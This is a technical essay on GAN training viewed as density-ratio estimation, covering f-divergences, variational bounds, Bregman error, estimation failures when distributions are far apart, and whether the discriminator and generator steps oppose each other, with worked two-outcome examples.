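# Density-ratio estimation in adversarial generative training: how the discriminator and generator steps interact

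## Density ratios, f-divergences and the two steps of GAN training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce new data resembling a given collection, such as new faces from a set of photographs. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples. The discriminator takes in real and artificial examples and outputs a probability that each is real. Training alternates between changing the discriminator's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) so that it sorts the examples better and changing the generator's parameters so that its examples score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method, and *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes it in much the same terms.

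Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, have overtaken GANs in image generation. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls GANs "no longer the frontier paradigm" but still considers them useful for generating an image in a single pass through the network. For example, Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, used GAN training to turn SDXL, a large text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. Their only training objective was an adversarial loss, apart from a penalty that keeps the discriminator smooth.

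GAN training can be described statistically as well as by the usual analogy of a contest between counterfeiters and police. In the statistical account, the discriminator estimates the ratio of two probability densities, and the generator uses that estimate to bring its own density closer to the data's. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, called this ratio estimate the key approximation that sets GANs apart from other generative models. He added that on this account the discriminator looks more like a teacher than an adversary.

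### A generator that has no usable density

A GAN generator G takes a list of random numbers z from a simple distribution, such as a hundred independent draws from a bell curve, and computes an example x = G(z). All the randomness comes from z. The outputs x follow a distribution with density q(x), which is loosely how concentrated the generator's probability is around x. The density of the real data, p(x), is unknown, but we have samples from it.

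The standard way to fit a model to data is maximum likelihood, which makes the training data as probable as possible under the model by adjusting the parameters to maximise the sum of log q(x) over the training examples. This requires the value of q(x) at every training example, which a GAN generator does not supply. Computing q(x) would require finding every z that G sends to the neighbourhood of x and adding up their probability. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, write this as the derivative of an integral over a region of z-space. They note that one cannot determine this region for a deep network with more outputs than inputs. Even when the region is known, the integral is often unknown, and the derivative, taken in as many dimensions as x has, is hard to compute. They call such models implicit because they specify a procedure for making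 data but no formula for its probability. Simulators in climate science and population genetics are also implicit models.

Another difficulty arises when z has fewer dimensions than x. The generator's outputs then cannot fill the space of x, so a typical training example may lie where the generator assigns no probability. The likelihood of that example is zero, and its log-likelihood is minus infinity.

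Other designs, such as normalising flows, keep a density that can be computed. A normalising flow, as Chen explains, is a generator built from invertible layers. One can run an image backwards to the z that produced it, compute the density of that z, and correct for how much the layers stretch or squeeze the space nearby. The model can then be trained directly by maximum likelihood. However, every layer must be invertible and z must have as many dimensions as x, whereas a GAN generator may be almost any differentiable function. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the missing density among the main disadvantages of their method. To report a likelihood, they had to place a small Gaussian over each generated sample and use the resulting mixture as a stand-in for q. They said this method has fairly high variance and does badly in high dimensions.

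The only remaining option is to use samples. We can draw as many examples from q as we like and compare them with the examples from p.

### The D-step and the G-step

The discriminator makes the comparison. Its output, D(x), is a number between 0 and 1. *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (Uehara, Sato and colleagues, 2016) calls a discriminator update the D-step and a generator update the G-step.

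In the D-step the generator stays fixed. The algorithm draws a small batch of real examples and an equally large batch of generated ones, and changes the discriminator's parameters so as to increase

V = E_p[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E_p means the average over real data and E_z the average over random inputs z. The first term is largest when D is near 1 on real examples, the second when D is near 0 on generated ones. This is the ordinary objective for training a two-class classifier.

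In the G-step the discriminator stays fixed. The algorithm draws fresh values of z and computes how the loss would change with each parameter of the generator. The calculation runs backwards through D to the generated example, then through G to its parameters. The real data play no direct part here; all information about them comes through D. Two losses are in common use, and the generator's parameters move so as to decrease one or the other:

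minimax loss: E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

non-saturating loss: −E_z[log D(G(z))]

The minimax loss comes directly from V. The discriminator's update raises V, and the generator's update lowers the only part of V that depends on G. A discriminator normally computes D by squashing an unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1. Early in training, the generated examples are poor and D rejects them with near certainty, so log(1 − D) is almost flat with respect to that score. If D = 0.01 on a bad sample, the slope of the minimax loss with respect to the score has size D, or 0.01, while the slope of the non-saturating loss has size 1 − D, or 0.99. The worst samples therefore get almost no correction from the minimax loss and nearly the full correction from the non-saturating loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the non-saturating loss for this reason and observed that it leaves the fixed point of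 the training dynamics unchanged. Goodfellow later described the change as a heuristic, since the game is no longer zero-sum and a single function V no longer describes both sides.

The 2014 algorithm allows k D-steps for each G-step. Training the discriminator to completion before each G-step would take too much computation and cause overfitting on finite data, so Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Li and colleagues use the same alternation, with the non-saturating loss in the G-step.

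### The density ratio, with two outcomes

The density ratio is

r(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The generator produces x too rarely where r is above 1 and too often where r is below 1. If r equals 1 everywhere, the generator has matched the data. A classifier can recover this ratio without computing p or q. The general proof takes some calculus, but a case with two outcomes needs only counting.

Suppose the data take two values, A and B, with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4), and the generator produces them with probabilities q = (0.5, 0.5). A mixture of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated examples contains about 1,100 As, of which about 600 are real, and about 900 Bs, of which about 400 are real. For an A, the optimal discriminator outputs the fraction of As that are real, 600/1,100 ≈ 0.545. For a B, it outputs 400/900 ≈ 0.444. Both values follow from the formula D = p/(p + q), which Goodfellow and colleagues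 derived for the optimal discriminator.

The odds, D/(1 − D), are 0.545/0.455 = 1.2 for A and 0.444/0.556 = 0.8 for B. The true density ratios are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The odds equal the density ratio exactly if the two batches are the same size. With twice as many real examples as generated ones, the odds would be twice the density ratio and would have to be divided by two.

A real discriminator has limited size and is trained on limited samples, so its odds only estimate the density ratio, but people still use this estimate, r̂(x), as the ratio. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (Xu, Nie and Vahdat, 2025) compresses diffusion models into one-step generators, weighting each generated sample by a function of p/q (here p is the density of the original diffusion model). The method takes this ratio from a GAN discriminator that is already part of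 the training.

### From the ratio to a divergence

A divergence is a single number for how far apart two distributions are. Many of the familiar ones are averages of some function of the density ratio. Given a convex function f (one whose graph curves upwards) with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

D_f(p||q) = E_q[f(p(x)/q(x))] = E_q[f(r(x))],

the average of f(r) over samples from q. It is never negative, and it is zero when p = q. The average runs over generated samples, which are free, and the only unknown inside it is r. A good ratio estimate would therefore open the way to a whole family of divergences.

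Four choices of f matter most for GANs. The last column gives the value of each resulting divergence for p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.5, 0.5), using natural logarithms.

| Divergence | f(r) | As a formula in p and q | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | r log r | average of log(p/q) under p | 0.0201 |
| Reverse KL | −log r | average of log(q/p) under q | 0.0204 |
| Pearson chi-squared | ½(r − 1)² | half the sum of (p − q)²/q | 0.0200 |
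| Jensen–Shannon | ½[r log r − (r + 1) log((r + 1)/2)] | mean of the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint | 0.0051 |

Maximum likelihood minimises KL, and Goodfellow and colleagues connected Jensen–Shannon with the original GAN. The first three values nearly agree because p and q are close. When r stays near 1, the four divergences in the table are nearly proportional to one another (Jensen–Shannon is about a quarter of each of the others), but they stop being proportional where r is very large or very small.

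Constants vary between papers. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), which extended GAN training to any f-divergence, omits the factor ½ in the Pearson and Jensen–Shannon rows, so its values are twice those above. Its table also has p in the denominator of the Pearson integral, although the f listed beside it implies q. Uehara and colleagues keep the ½ for Pearson but write KL as r log r − r + 1 and reverse KL as −log r + r − 1. The extra terms give f zero slope at r = 1 and don't change the divergence when r is the true ratio, because the true ratio averages to 1 under q. An estimated ratio need not average to 1, and when it doesn't, the two forms of f give different values.

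### Missing peaks, and scoring images

When a generator is too simple to match the data, the choice of divergence determines what it misses. Where the data have a peak but the generator puts almost no probability, r is huge. This adds a lot to KL, while the contribution to reverse KL shrinks towards zero. Where the generator produces examples but there are hardly any data, r is near zero, and the large contribution is to reverse KL instead. Minimising KL is therefore mode-covering, which means the generator tends to spread over all the peaks (modes) of the data, even if it produces implausible samples in between. Minimising reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the generator tends to fit some peaks well and ignore the others. Goodfellow illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two well-separated peaks. The curve spreads across both peaks under KL and sits on one of them under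 reverse KL.

Jensen–Shannon lies between KL and reverse KL, and Xu and colleagues grade it "medium" for mode-seeking. When Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians by exact numerical minimisation, the best standard deviation was 1.63 for reverse KL, 1.75 for Jensen–Shannon, 1.83 for KL and 1.93 for Pearson. This is the expected order, though the differences are modest. GANs often produce fewer kinds of example than their capacity allows, a failure called mode collapse. Goodfellow pointed out that reverse KL does not explain this, because it also favours covering as many peaks as the model can manage. A missing peak in a GAN's output is therefore not necessarily a sign of reverse KL.

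For images nobody can compute these divergences directly, so experiments mostly report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an existing image-recognition network, and recorded the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its internal features for each set. The distance is

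FID = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + Tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p Σ_q)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. The one-step SDXL generator of Li and colleagues scored 11.03 on COCO-10K, a benchmark of captioned photographs; scores on different datasets are not comparable.

FID measures image quality only roughly, and it no longer works for the best-scoring generators. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, held-out real images score 1.68 against the training images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports that many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, although people can still easily tell generated images from real ones. It lowered a one-step generator's score to 0.72 by training on the distance itself. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes cases where individual images get better while FID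 gets worse. A large drop in FID between two versions of the same weak GAN is still fairly good evidence of improvement, but a small drop is little evidence. FID is also not an f-divergence.

### A ratio for one generator only

The ratio r = p/q is defined for one particular generator distribution q, and the G-step is meant to change q.

In the two-outcome example, suppose a G-step moves the generator from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), halfway to the data. The true ratios are now 0.6/0.55 = 1.09 and 0.4/0.45 = 0.89. The discriminator has not been updated, so it still outputs 0.545 and 0.444. Its odds, which were exact before the G-step, are still 1.2 and 0.8, so the first is now 10% too high and the second is 10% too low. A refitted discriminator would output 0.522 and 0.471. The old ratio also no longer averages to 1, since its average under the new q is 1.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 1.02.

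Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that alternating the two steps keeps D near its optimum only "so long as G changes slowly enough". Uehara and colleagues wrote that the G-step makes the ratio estimate inaccurate and the next D-step has to refit it, which they took to mean that the two steps work adversarially. This leaves open whether the steps do work against each other, and how far a generator can lower an f-divergence by following a ratio estimate that its own updates keep making inaccurate.

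## Derivation: training a discriminator estimates the density ratio

In the two-outcome example, we could recover the density ratio by counting. In the general case, we rewrite the f-divergence so that only averages over samples remain. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan developed this argument in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008), before GANs existed, to measure the divergence between two fixed distributions. Their definition of the f-divergence reverses the order of p and q used here.

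### The variational bound

A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines. The tangent to f with slope t is the line tu − f*(t), where

f*(t) = sup_u [tu − f(u)]

is the convex conjugate of f (sup means the largest value over all u). So for every u and every t,

f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t),

with equality when t = f'(u), the slope of f at u.

Now let u be the true ratio r(x), and let t be T(x), the output of any function of x, such as a neural network. Averaging the left side under q gives the f-divergence. On the right, the average of r(x)T(x) under q equals the average of T(x) under p, because q(x)r(x) = p(x). Therefore

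D_f(p||q) ≥ E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)].

This is the variational bound. The unknown ratio no longer appears on the right, so we can estimate both terms from samples of p and q. Every T gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the bound is exact when T = f'(r). Maximizing the right side over T therefore gives both the divergence and f'(r), a known function of the density ratio r.

The bound becomes the original GAN objective, V = E_p[log D] + E_q[log(1 − D)], when T = log D and f(r) = r log r − (r + 1) log(r + 1), whose conjugate is −log(1 − e^t). Because f(1) is −log 4 instead of zero, the maximum of V over D is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus log 4. In the two-outcome example, this maximum is −1.376, compared with −1.386 when the generator matches the data.

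In their Gaussian-fitting experiment, Nowozin and colleagues also compared the bound with exact divergences. Their T was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. After training, the bound was 0.2801 for KL and 0.2415 for reverse KL, while the best possible Gaussian has divergences of 0.2831 and 0.2480. The trained Gaussian's divergence can't be lower than the best one's, so, sampling noise aside, the network underestimated it by at least about 1% for KL and 3% for reverse KL. That is a good result, but the problem had only one dimension and each batch had 1,024 samples.

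### The gap is the error in the ratio

Suppose the network outputs a ratio estimate r̂, and we set T = f'(r̂). The tangent with this slope touches the curve at r̂, so f*(f'(r̂)) = r̂f'(r̂) − f(r̂), and the bound becomes

E_p[f'(r̂)] − E_q[r̂f'(r̂) − f(r̂)].

With its sign reversed, this is the Bregman loss, which Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori used in 2012 as a general framework for density-ratio estimation. The name comes from the Bregman divergence,

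B(r, r̂) = f(r) − f(r̂) − f'(r̂)(r − r̂),

which is the height of the curve at r above the tangent drawn at r̂. It is never negative, and for a strictly convex f it is zero only when r̂ = r. Averaging it under q, and again using q(x)r(x) = p(x), gives

D_f(p||q) − bound = E_q[B(r, r̂)].

The shortfall of the bound is exactly the average Bregman error of the ratio estimate.

We can check this on the two-outcome example, where r = (1.2, 0.8) and KL is 0.0201. The estimate r̂ = (1.1, 0.9), which is too close to 1 on both outcomes, gives a bound of 0.0150. The Bregman errors are 0.0044 for A and 0.0058 for B, and their average, 0.0051, equals the gap between KL and the bound. The plug-in estimate E_q[f(r̂)], which substitutes r̂ for r in the divergence formula, is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. It gives 0.0050 for this r̂, about a quarter of the true value, and 0.0823 for r̂ = (1.4, 0.6),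 about four times the true value.

Uehara and colleagues used this identity to connect f-GAN with density-ratio estimation. While the generator is fixed, D_f(p||q) is constant, so any increase in the bound reduces the Bregman error by the same amount. Their own method, b-GAN, trains r̂ directly. Training T in f-GAN is therefore the same optimisation, up to a change of variables.

The choice of f still matters because it determines how heavily each error is penalized. For small errors, B is approximately ½f''(r)(r̂ − r)². Pearson gives the squared error a weight of 1, while KL divides it by r, reverse KL by r², and the original GAN by r(r + 1). If the true ratio is 10 and the estimate is 11, the Bregman error is 0.5 for Pearson, 0.047 for KL and 0.004 for the original GAN. Training an ordinary discriminator therefore penalizes errors in large ratios only slightly.

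### What the discriminator's output means

The table lists the optimal output of each kind of discriminator and the formula that recovers the density ratio from it. The Pearson row uses f(r) = ½(r − 1)²; without the ½, the optimal output is 2(r − 1).

| Method | Output | Value at the optimum | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | D, between 0 and 1 | r/(1 + r) | D/(1 − D) |
| f-GAN with KL | T, any number | 1 + log r | exp(T − 1) |
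| f-GAN with reverse KL | T, negative | −1/r | −1/T |
| f-GAN with Pearson | T, any number | r − 1 | T + 1 |
| b-GAN, any f | r̂, positive | r | r̂ |
| Least-squares GAN | D, any number | r/(1 + r) | D/(1 − D) |

Least-squares GAN trains D by squared error to output 1 on real examples and 0 on generated ones. At each x the best D minimises p(D − 1)² + qD², and setting the derivative to zero gives D = p/(p + q), as in the original GAN. However, this network's output can fall outside the range 0 to 1. An output of 1.02 on an obviously real image barely increases the squared error, but it implies a density ratio D/(1 − D) of −51.

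In f-GAN, the output has to stay where f* is finite, so Nowozin and colleagues let the network compute an unrestricted score v and pass it through a final function that depends on f. For the original GAN and for reverse KL, the optimal v is log r. They also point out that f'(1) works as a classification threshold, since examples with outputs above it are more likely to be real.

### Why a Wasserstein critic gives no ratio

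In the Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant, the discriminator is usually called a critic. It maximises E_p[T] − E_q[T] over functions T whose slope is nowhere greater than 1. The maximum is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn q into p.

Suppose A and B lie a distance 1 apart. With p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the objective is 0.1 × (T(A) − T(B)), and the best critic makes T(A) − T(B) as large as the slope limit allows, which is 1. If p were (0.9, 0.1), the distance between p and q would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 and the ratio at A would rise from 1.2 to 1.8, but the best critic would be the same function.

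*Bridging the Gap Between f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs* (Song and Ermon, 2019) explains formally why the formula T = f'(r) does not recover a density ratio from a Wasserstein critic. One can write the Wasserstein objective as a variational bound with f*(t) = t, but the corresponding f is zero at r = 1 and infinite everywhere else. It has no derivative, so there is no f' to invert. The paper's alternative, KL-WGAN, recovers a ratio by weighting the generated samples.

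### When p and q are far apart

The gap identity concerns exact averages over p and q. With finite samples, a discriminator can reach an almost perfect score while its ratio estimate is badly wrong. If D = 0.999 on a real example, the implied ratio is 999, and if D = 0.9999, it is 9,999. This tenfold difference in the ratio changes log D by only 0.0009.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this failure the density chasm. In their demonstration, p is a bell curve with standard deviation 0.000001 and q is one with standard deviation 1. Their model of the ratio had the correct form and one unknown parameter, which they fitted by grid search, so the error could not come from a poor model or a poor optimiser. With 10,000 samples, the fitted parameter was still far from the truth. The chance that even one of 10,000 draws from q lands in the narrow region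 where p is concentrated is below 2%. Without a draw there, the sample contains no information about q's density in that region, which the ratio depends on.

Over the range Rhodes and colleagues tested, the number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. They found that classifiers usually work when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) and often fail badly above that. This is a rule of thumb at best, since the KL divergence in their own demonstration is only about 13 nats. In high dimensions, even small differences in each coordinate can push the divergence past 20 nats. Two normal distributions with equal variance and means one standard deviation apart have a KL divergence of half a nat, and the same shift in 100 independent coordinates gives 50 nats.

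Image GANs begin training in this situation. Uehara and colleagues observed that the ratio is at first enormous on real images and tiny on generated ones, and that b-GAN did not work properly when r̂ could take any positive value. They therefore passed the output through a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) and multiplied the result by two. This stabilises training, but r̂ can then never exceed 2, even for kinds of real images that the generator almost never produces.

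The remedy of Rhodes and colleagues is to cross the chasm in steps. They blend samples from p and q in gradually changing proportions to make a chain of intermediate datasets, train a classifier between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios:

p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × … × (m_K/q).

Each classification problem is hard enough that a good score requires an accurate ratio. With three intermediate datasets and the same 10,000 samples, the estimate in the demonstration was almost exactly right. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes another approach, which passes both sets of samples through the same invertible function before comparing them. This leaves the ratio unchanged because the function rescales p and q by the same factor at each point. For a GAN, the chain of intermediate datasets would take a lot of computation, because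 the datasets depend on q and every G-step would make the whole chain out of date.

### Finite samples, and the case for the Pearson loss

Even when p and q overlap well, the network is trained only on sample averages, and it will fit their noise if it is flexible enough. For the KL version of the estimate, Nguyen and colleagues showed that the error from n samples shrinks like n^(−α/(d+2α)) if the true ratio has α derivatives in d dimensions and α is greater than d/2. No method can do better in the worst case. When α is only slightly more than d/2, this rate is close to n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many samples. The theorem offers no practical assurance for images, because even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the ratio would need more than 1,536 derivatives.

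The theory also requires bounds on the ratio. Nguyen and colleagues consider an upper bound on the candidate ratios a mild condition and a lower bound a much stricter one. The lower bound is needed because log r̂ goes to minus infinity as r̂ approaches zero.

Uehara and colleagues built an argument for the Pearson loss on this point. Leaving out constants, the two losses are

Pearson: E_q[½r̂²] − E_p[r̂]

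KL: E_q[r̂] − E_p[log r̂].

Suppose every candidate r̂ lies between 0 and some cap C. Then ½r̂² has slope at most C, and a standard theorem bounds how far the sample average can stray from the true average for all candidates at once. The same theorem does not apply to KL, because the slope of log r̂ is 1/r̂, which grows without bound near zero. The appendix that contains this argument swaps p and q in the Pearson loss, so minimising the loss as printed there would yield q/p. The table of losses in the main text has them in the correct places. Correcting the error changes which term of the final bound carries the factor C but does not affect the reasoning.

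The argument shows only that one method of proof fails for KL, not that the KL error is large. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the KL estimate of the ratio converges at the best possible rate with only an upper limit on the candidates; they needed the lower limit for the estimate of the divergence. The argument also depends heavily on the cap C. Without a cap, large ratios dominate the Pearson loss because it squares them. In the demonstration with the narrow bell curve, KL is about 13 but the Pearson divergence is about 350,000.

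### Estimating a relative ratio

A less arbitrary way to keep the ratio within limits is to compare p with a mixture of p and q:

r_α = p/(αp + (1 − α)q) = r/(αr + 1 − α), with α between 0 and 1.

This relative density ratio, r_α, never exceeds 1/α, because the denominator is always at least αp. In practice, one draws a fraction α of the comparison samples from the real data. Uehara and colleagues used α = 0.2 in b-GAN's KL version, which caps the ratio at 5. Because r_α still goes to zero wherever p does, their justification that this has the same effect as a lower limit on the ratio cannot be quite right.

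With α = ½, the relative ratio is 2p/(p + q), which is twice the optimal output of an ordinary discriminator. In this sense, the original GAN estimates a relative ratio. Problems arise only when one converts it into p/q, because nearly equal relative ratios can correspond to very different plain ratios. For example, relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.998 correspond to plain ratios of 99 and 999.

In *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) used α = ½ to find where generators go wrong. They credit the idea to Yamada and colleagues and train the network on a variational bound for the squared Hellinger distance, the f-divergence with f(r) = ½(√r − 1)². In one test they drew 1,000 samples from each of two bell curves and moved the curves apart. At a separation of 8 the curves barely overlap, so the squared Hellinger distance between p and q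 should be close to its maximum of 1. The estimate based on the plain ratio was far below 1, whereas the relative version, which measures the distance from p to the mixture, almost exactly reached its maximum of 0.293.

They then measured accuracy on mixtures with a known relative ratio, embedded in spaces of up to 100 dimensions. The table shows the mean squared error over 100 repetitions. The kernel methods model the ratio as a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on data points. uLSIF fits it with the Pearson loss, and KLIEP with the KL loss.

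| Dimensions, noise | Neural network, Hellinger loss | uLSIF (Pearson) | KLIEP (KL) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, none | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 20, 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 40, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 40, 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 100, 0.3 | 0.19 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The neural network did best in every case but the simplest. This doesn't show that the Hellinger loss is better than the classification loss, since the classifier was logistic regression, not a neural network. In the kernel columns, the KL method beat the Pearson method in three of the five cases and tied in one. The two programs chose their settings differently, so the results may not reflect the methods alone, but they don't support a general preference for Pearson.

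Xu, Wei and Ma also proved a convergence rate for neural networks that does not "directly depend on the dimension". It depends on a combined measure of the ratio's smoothness in each direction. If the ratio is equally smooth in all directions, that measure is the smoothness divided by the number of dimensions, and the rate matches Nguyen and colleagues' apart from a logarithmic factor. The rate improves on theirs only if p and q differ in just a few directions.

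On images of handwritten digits, the score (0 for a perfect match, 0.293 for no overlap) was 0.135 for a GAN and 0.277 for a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator. Sorting the real digits by relative ratio showed that the GAN produced too few 1s and 6s. A diffusion model of celebrity faces did much worse than its realistic pictures would suggest. Of 160,000 generated faces, 159,719 had a relative ratio below that of every real face. But the network estimating the ratio had trained on those same faces, and a flexible network can separate two sets of images partly by memorising them, so I would take that figure as a sign that the two sets are distinguishable, not as a measurement of the ratio.

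### Estimating the ratio from a displacement field

All the estimators so far learn from samples of both p and q. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, replaces the samples of q with its score, s_q, which is the gradient of log q(x). The unknown in this method is a displacement field v, which assigns to each point x a direction and a distance to move. The Stein operator turns the field into an ordinary function:

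A_q v = s_q · v + ∇·v,

where ∇·v, the divergence of the field in the sense of vector calculus, measures how much the field spreads points out. For well-behaved fields this function averages to zero under q. Liu models log r as −A_q v plus a constant and finds v by maximising

−log E_p[exp(A_q v)],

which is a lower bound on the reverse KL divergence. The only average in it runs over real data. If v is a weighted sum of fixed fields, the problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a false maximum.

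To see what v means, let q and p be bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and m. Then log r = mx − m²/2 and s_q = −x. The constant field v = m gives −A_q v = mx, which is log r up to a constant, and moving every point of q by m gives p. In general, a full step along the optimal field need not carry q onto p, but a small fraction η of that step multiplies the density of q by approximately r^η, up to a constant factor. One therefore takes a small step, estimates the ratio again and repeats.

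Liu applied the method to a diffusion model that infers a simulator's ten parameters from its output, after the distribution of those parameters had changed. A classifier was used to tell the model's samples from correct ones, with an accuracy of 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The method lowered the accuracy from 0.724 to 0.523, and retraining on 100,000 new simulations lowered it to 0.511. Resampling the model's output using a classifier's estimate of the density ratio raised it to 0.816, though the resampling itself may have caused part of the increase.

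When the correct distribution had two separate peaks, the correction stopped at 0.573, while retraining reached 0.510, because small smooth steps have difficulty moving probability across a gap. Liu also warns that very flexible fields can make the estimate unstable in high dimensions. A more basic obstacle for GANs is that the method needs the score of q at the real examples, which a GAN generator cannot supply.

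## Derivation: how the two steps alternate and why they are said to oppose each other

The estimators described so far compare two fixed distributions. In GAN training, each G-step changes q, and so changes the discriminator's estimation problem. Uehara and colleagues built b-GAN around the alternation between discriminator and generator steps, and the claim that the two steps work against each other comes from their account of it.

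### The b-GAN algorithm

b-GAN has two networks, a generator G and a network that outputs the ratio estimate r̂ directly. Each round of training has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of real examples x and an equally large batch of random inputs z.
2. D-step: with the generator fixed, take one gradient step on the parameters of r̂ to reduce the Bregman loss, E_q[r̂f'(r̂) − f(r̂)] − E_p[f'(r̂)].
3. G-step: with the parameters of r̂ fixed, take one gradient step on the generator's parameters to reduce the plug-in estimate, E_q[f(r̂)].

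Both steps replace the averages E_p and E_q with averages over the batches. For the Pearson divergence, the G-step loss is E_q[½(r̂ − 1)²].

The Bregman loss is the variational bound with its sign reversed, so the D-step raises the bound. The G-step loss comes from a substitution. The generator should lower D_f(p||q) = E_q[f(p/q)], but p is unknown. If r̂ is accurate, r̂q is close to p, and putting r̂q in place of p gives

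D_f(r̂q||q) = E_q[f(r̂)].

Uehara and colleagues saw an advantage in training b-GAN's generator on the loss they derived. The original GAN instead replaces the generator's minimax loss with the non-saturating one.

The substitute density r̂q need not add up to 1, which restricts the choice of f. With f(r) = r log r, the G-step loss is lowest at r̂ = 1/e ≈ 0.37, so minimizing it would push the generator toward examples that, according to the estimated ratio, it already produces almost three times too often. To prevent this, Uehara and colleagues required f to have zero slope at r = 1. Writing KL with f(r) = r log r − r + 1 meets this requirement and moves the minimum to r̂ = 1.

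Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan started from the same assumption, that r̂ is nearly exact, and reached a different generator loss. They took the average Bregman error,

E_q[r̂f'(r̂) − f(r̂)] − E_p[f'(r̂)] + D_f(p||q),

and collected the terms that depend on q. One of these is the unknown divergence. Replacing it with E_q[f(r̂)] cancels another term and leaves E_q[r̂f'(r̂)]. For Pearson this is the average of r̂² − r̂, which is lowest at r̂ = ½, a value that means the generator produces x twice as often as it should. The assumption of a nearly exact ratio therefore doesn't determine the generator's loss. Of the two results, only b-GAN's is lowest where the estimated ratio is 1.

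### How the G-step makes the ratio estimate inaccurate

The G-step changes q but not r̂. In the two-outcome example, after q moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), the old ratio (1.2, 0.8) gives r̂q = (0.66, 0.36), which no longer equals p = (0.6, 0.4). The substitution behind the G-step loss therefore becomes less accurate as the generator moves. The estimate isn't exact before the G-step either, because the D-step takes a single gradient step rather than fitting the discriminator completely.

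Uehara and colleagues defended the G-step by arguing that its loss is zero when the generator matches the data. That is true only if r̂ changes along with q. With r̂ fixed at (1.2, 0.8), the Pearson loss at q = p is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.02. The loss reaches zero only after another D-step brings r̂ to 1, so the defence applies to the repeated alternation, not to any single G-step.

Besides calling the alternation adversarial, they made a more specific claim, that the D-step increases D_f(r̂q||q) and the G-step decreases it.

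### Testing the claim

The claim comes from rewriting the Bregman loss as

Bregman loss = ∫ f'(r̂)(r̂q − p) dx − D_f(r̂q||q).

The plug-in estimate appears here with a minus sign. If the first term stayed constant, lowering the loss would raise the plug-in estimate. But the first term also depends on r̂, and Uehara and colleagues' argument leaves it out. Call it M. Since the bound is the negative of the loss,

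bound = plug-in estimate − M.

The table shows all three quantities for p = (0.6, 0.4), q = (0.5, 0.5) and the Pearson divergence, whose true value is 0.02.

| Ratio estimate r̂ | Plug-in estimate | M | Variational bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.005 | −0.010 | 0.015 |
| (1.2, 0.8), exact | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | 0.320 | 0.480 | −0.160 |

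Suppose r̂ starts at (1.8, 0.2), which exaggerates the difference between p and q. Contrary to the claim, refitting it to (1.2, 0.8) lowers the plug-in estimate from 0.32 to 0.02. The bound rises from −0.16 to 0.02, as it must. A partial D-step that moves r̂ a tenth of the way, to (1.74, 0.26), also lowers the plug-in estimate, to 0.274, and raises the bound, to −0.126.

The neglected term determines whether the plug-in estimate rises or falls. If r̂ moves a small fraction η of the way towards the true ratio, the estimate changes by about −ηM. It rises when M is negative, which happens in the table when r̂ is too close to 1, and falls when M is positive.

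Early in training, M is probably negative. We can write it as E_q[r̂f'(r̂)] − E_p[f'(r̂)], where f'(r̂) is negative for r̂ below 1 and positive for r̂ above 1. If r̂ is below 1 on nearly all generated examples and above 1 on nearly all real ones, both terms make M negative. The claim is then likely to hold for a D-step that moves r̂ towards the true ratio.

The D-step can lower the plug-in estimate when the preceding G-step has improved the generator. For example, when the generator moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), the old ratio (1.2, 0.8) overstates the difference between the generator and the data. The plug-in estimate is still 0.020 until the D-step refits the ratio, which lowers the estimate to the new divergence, 0.005.

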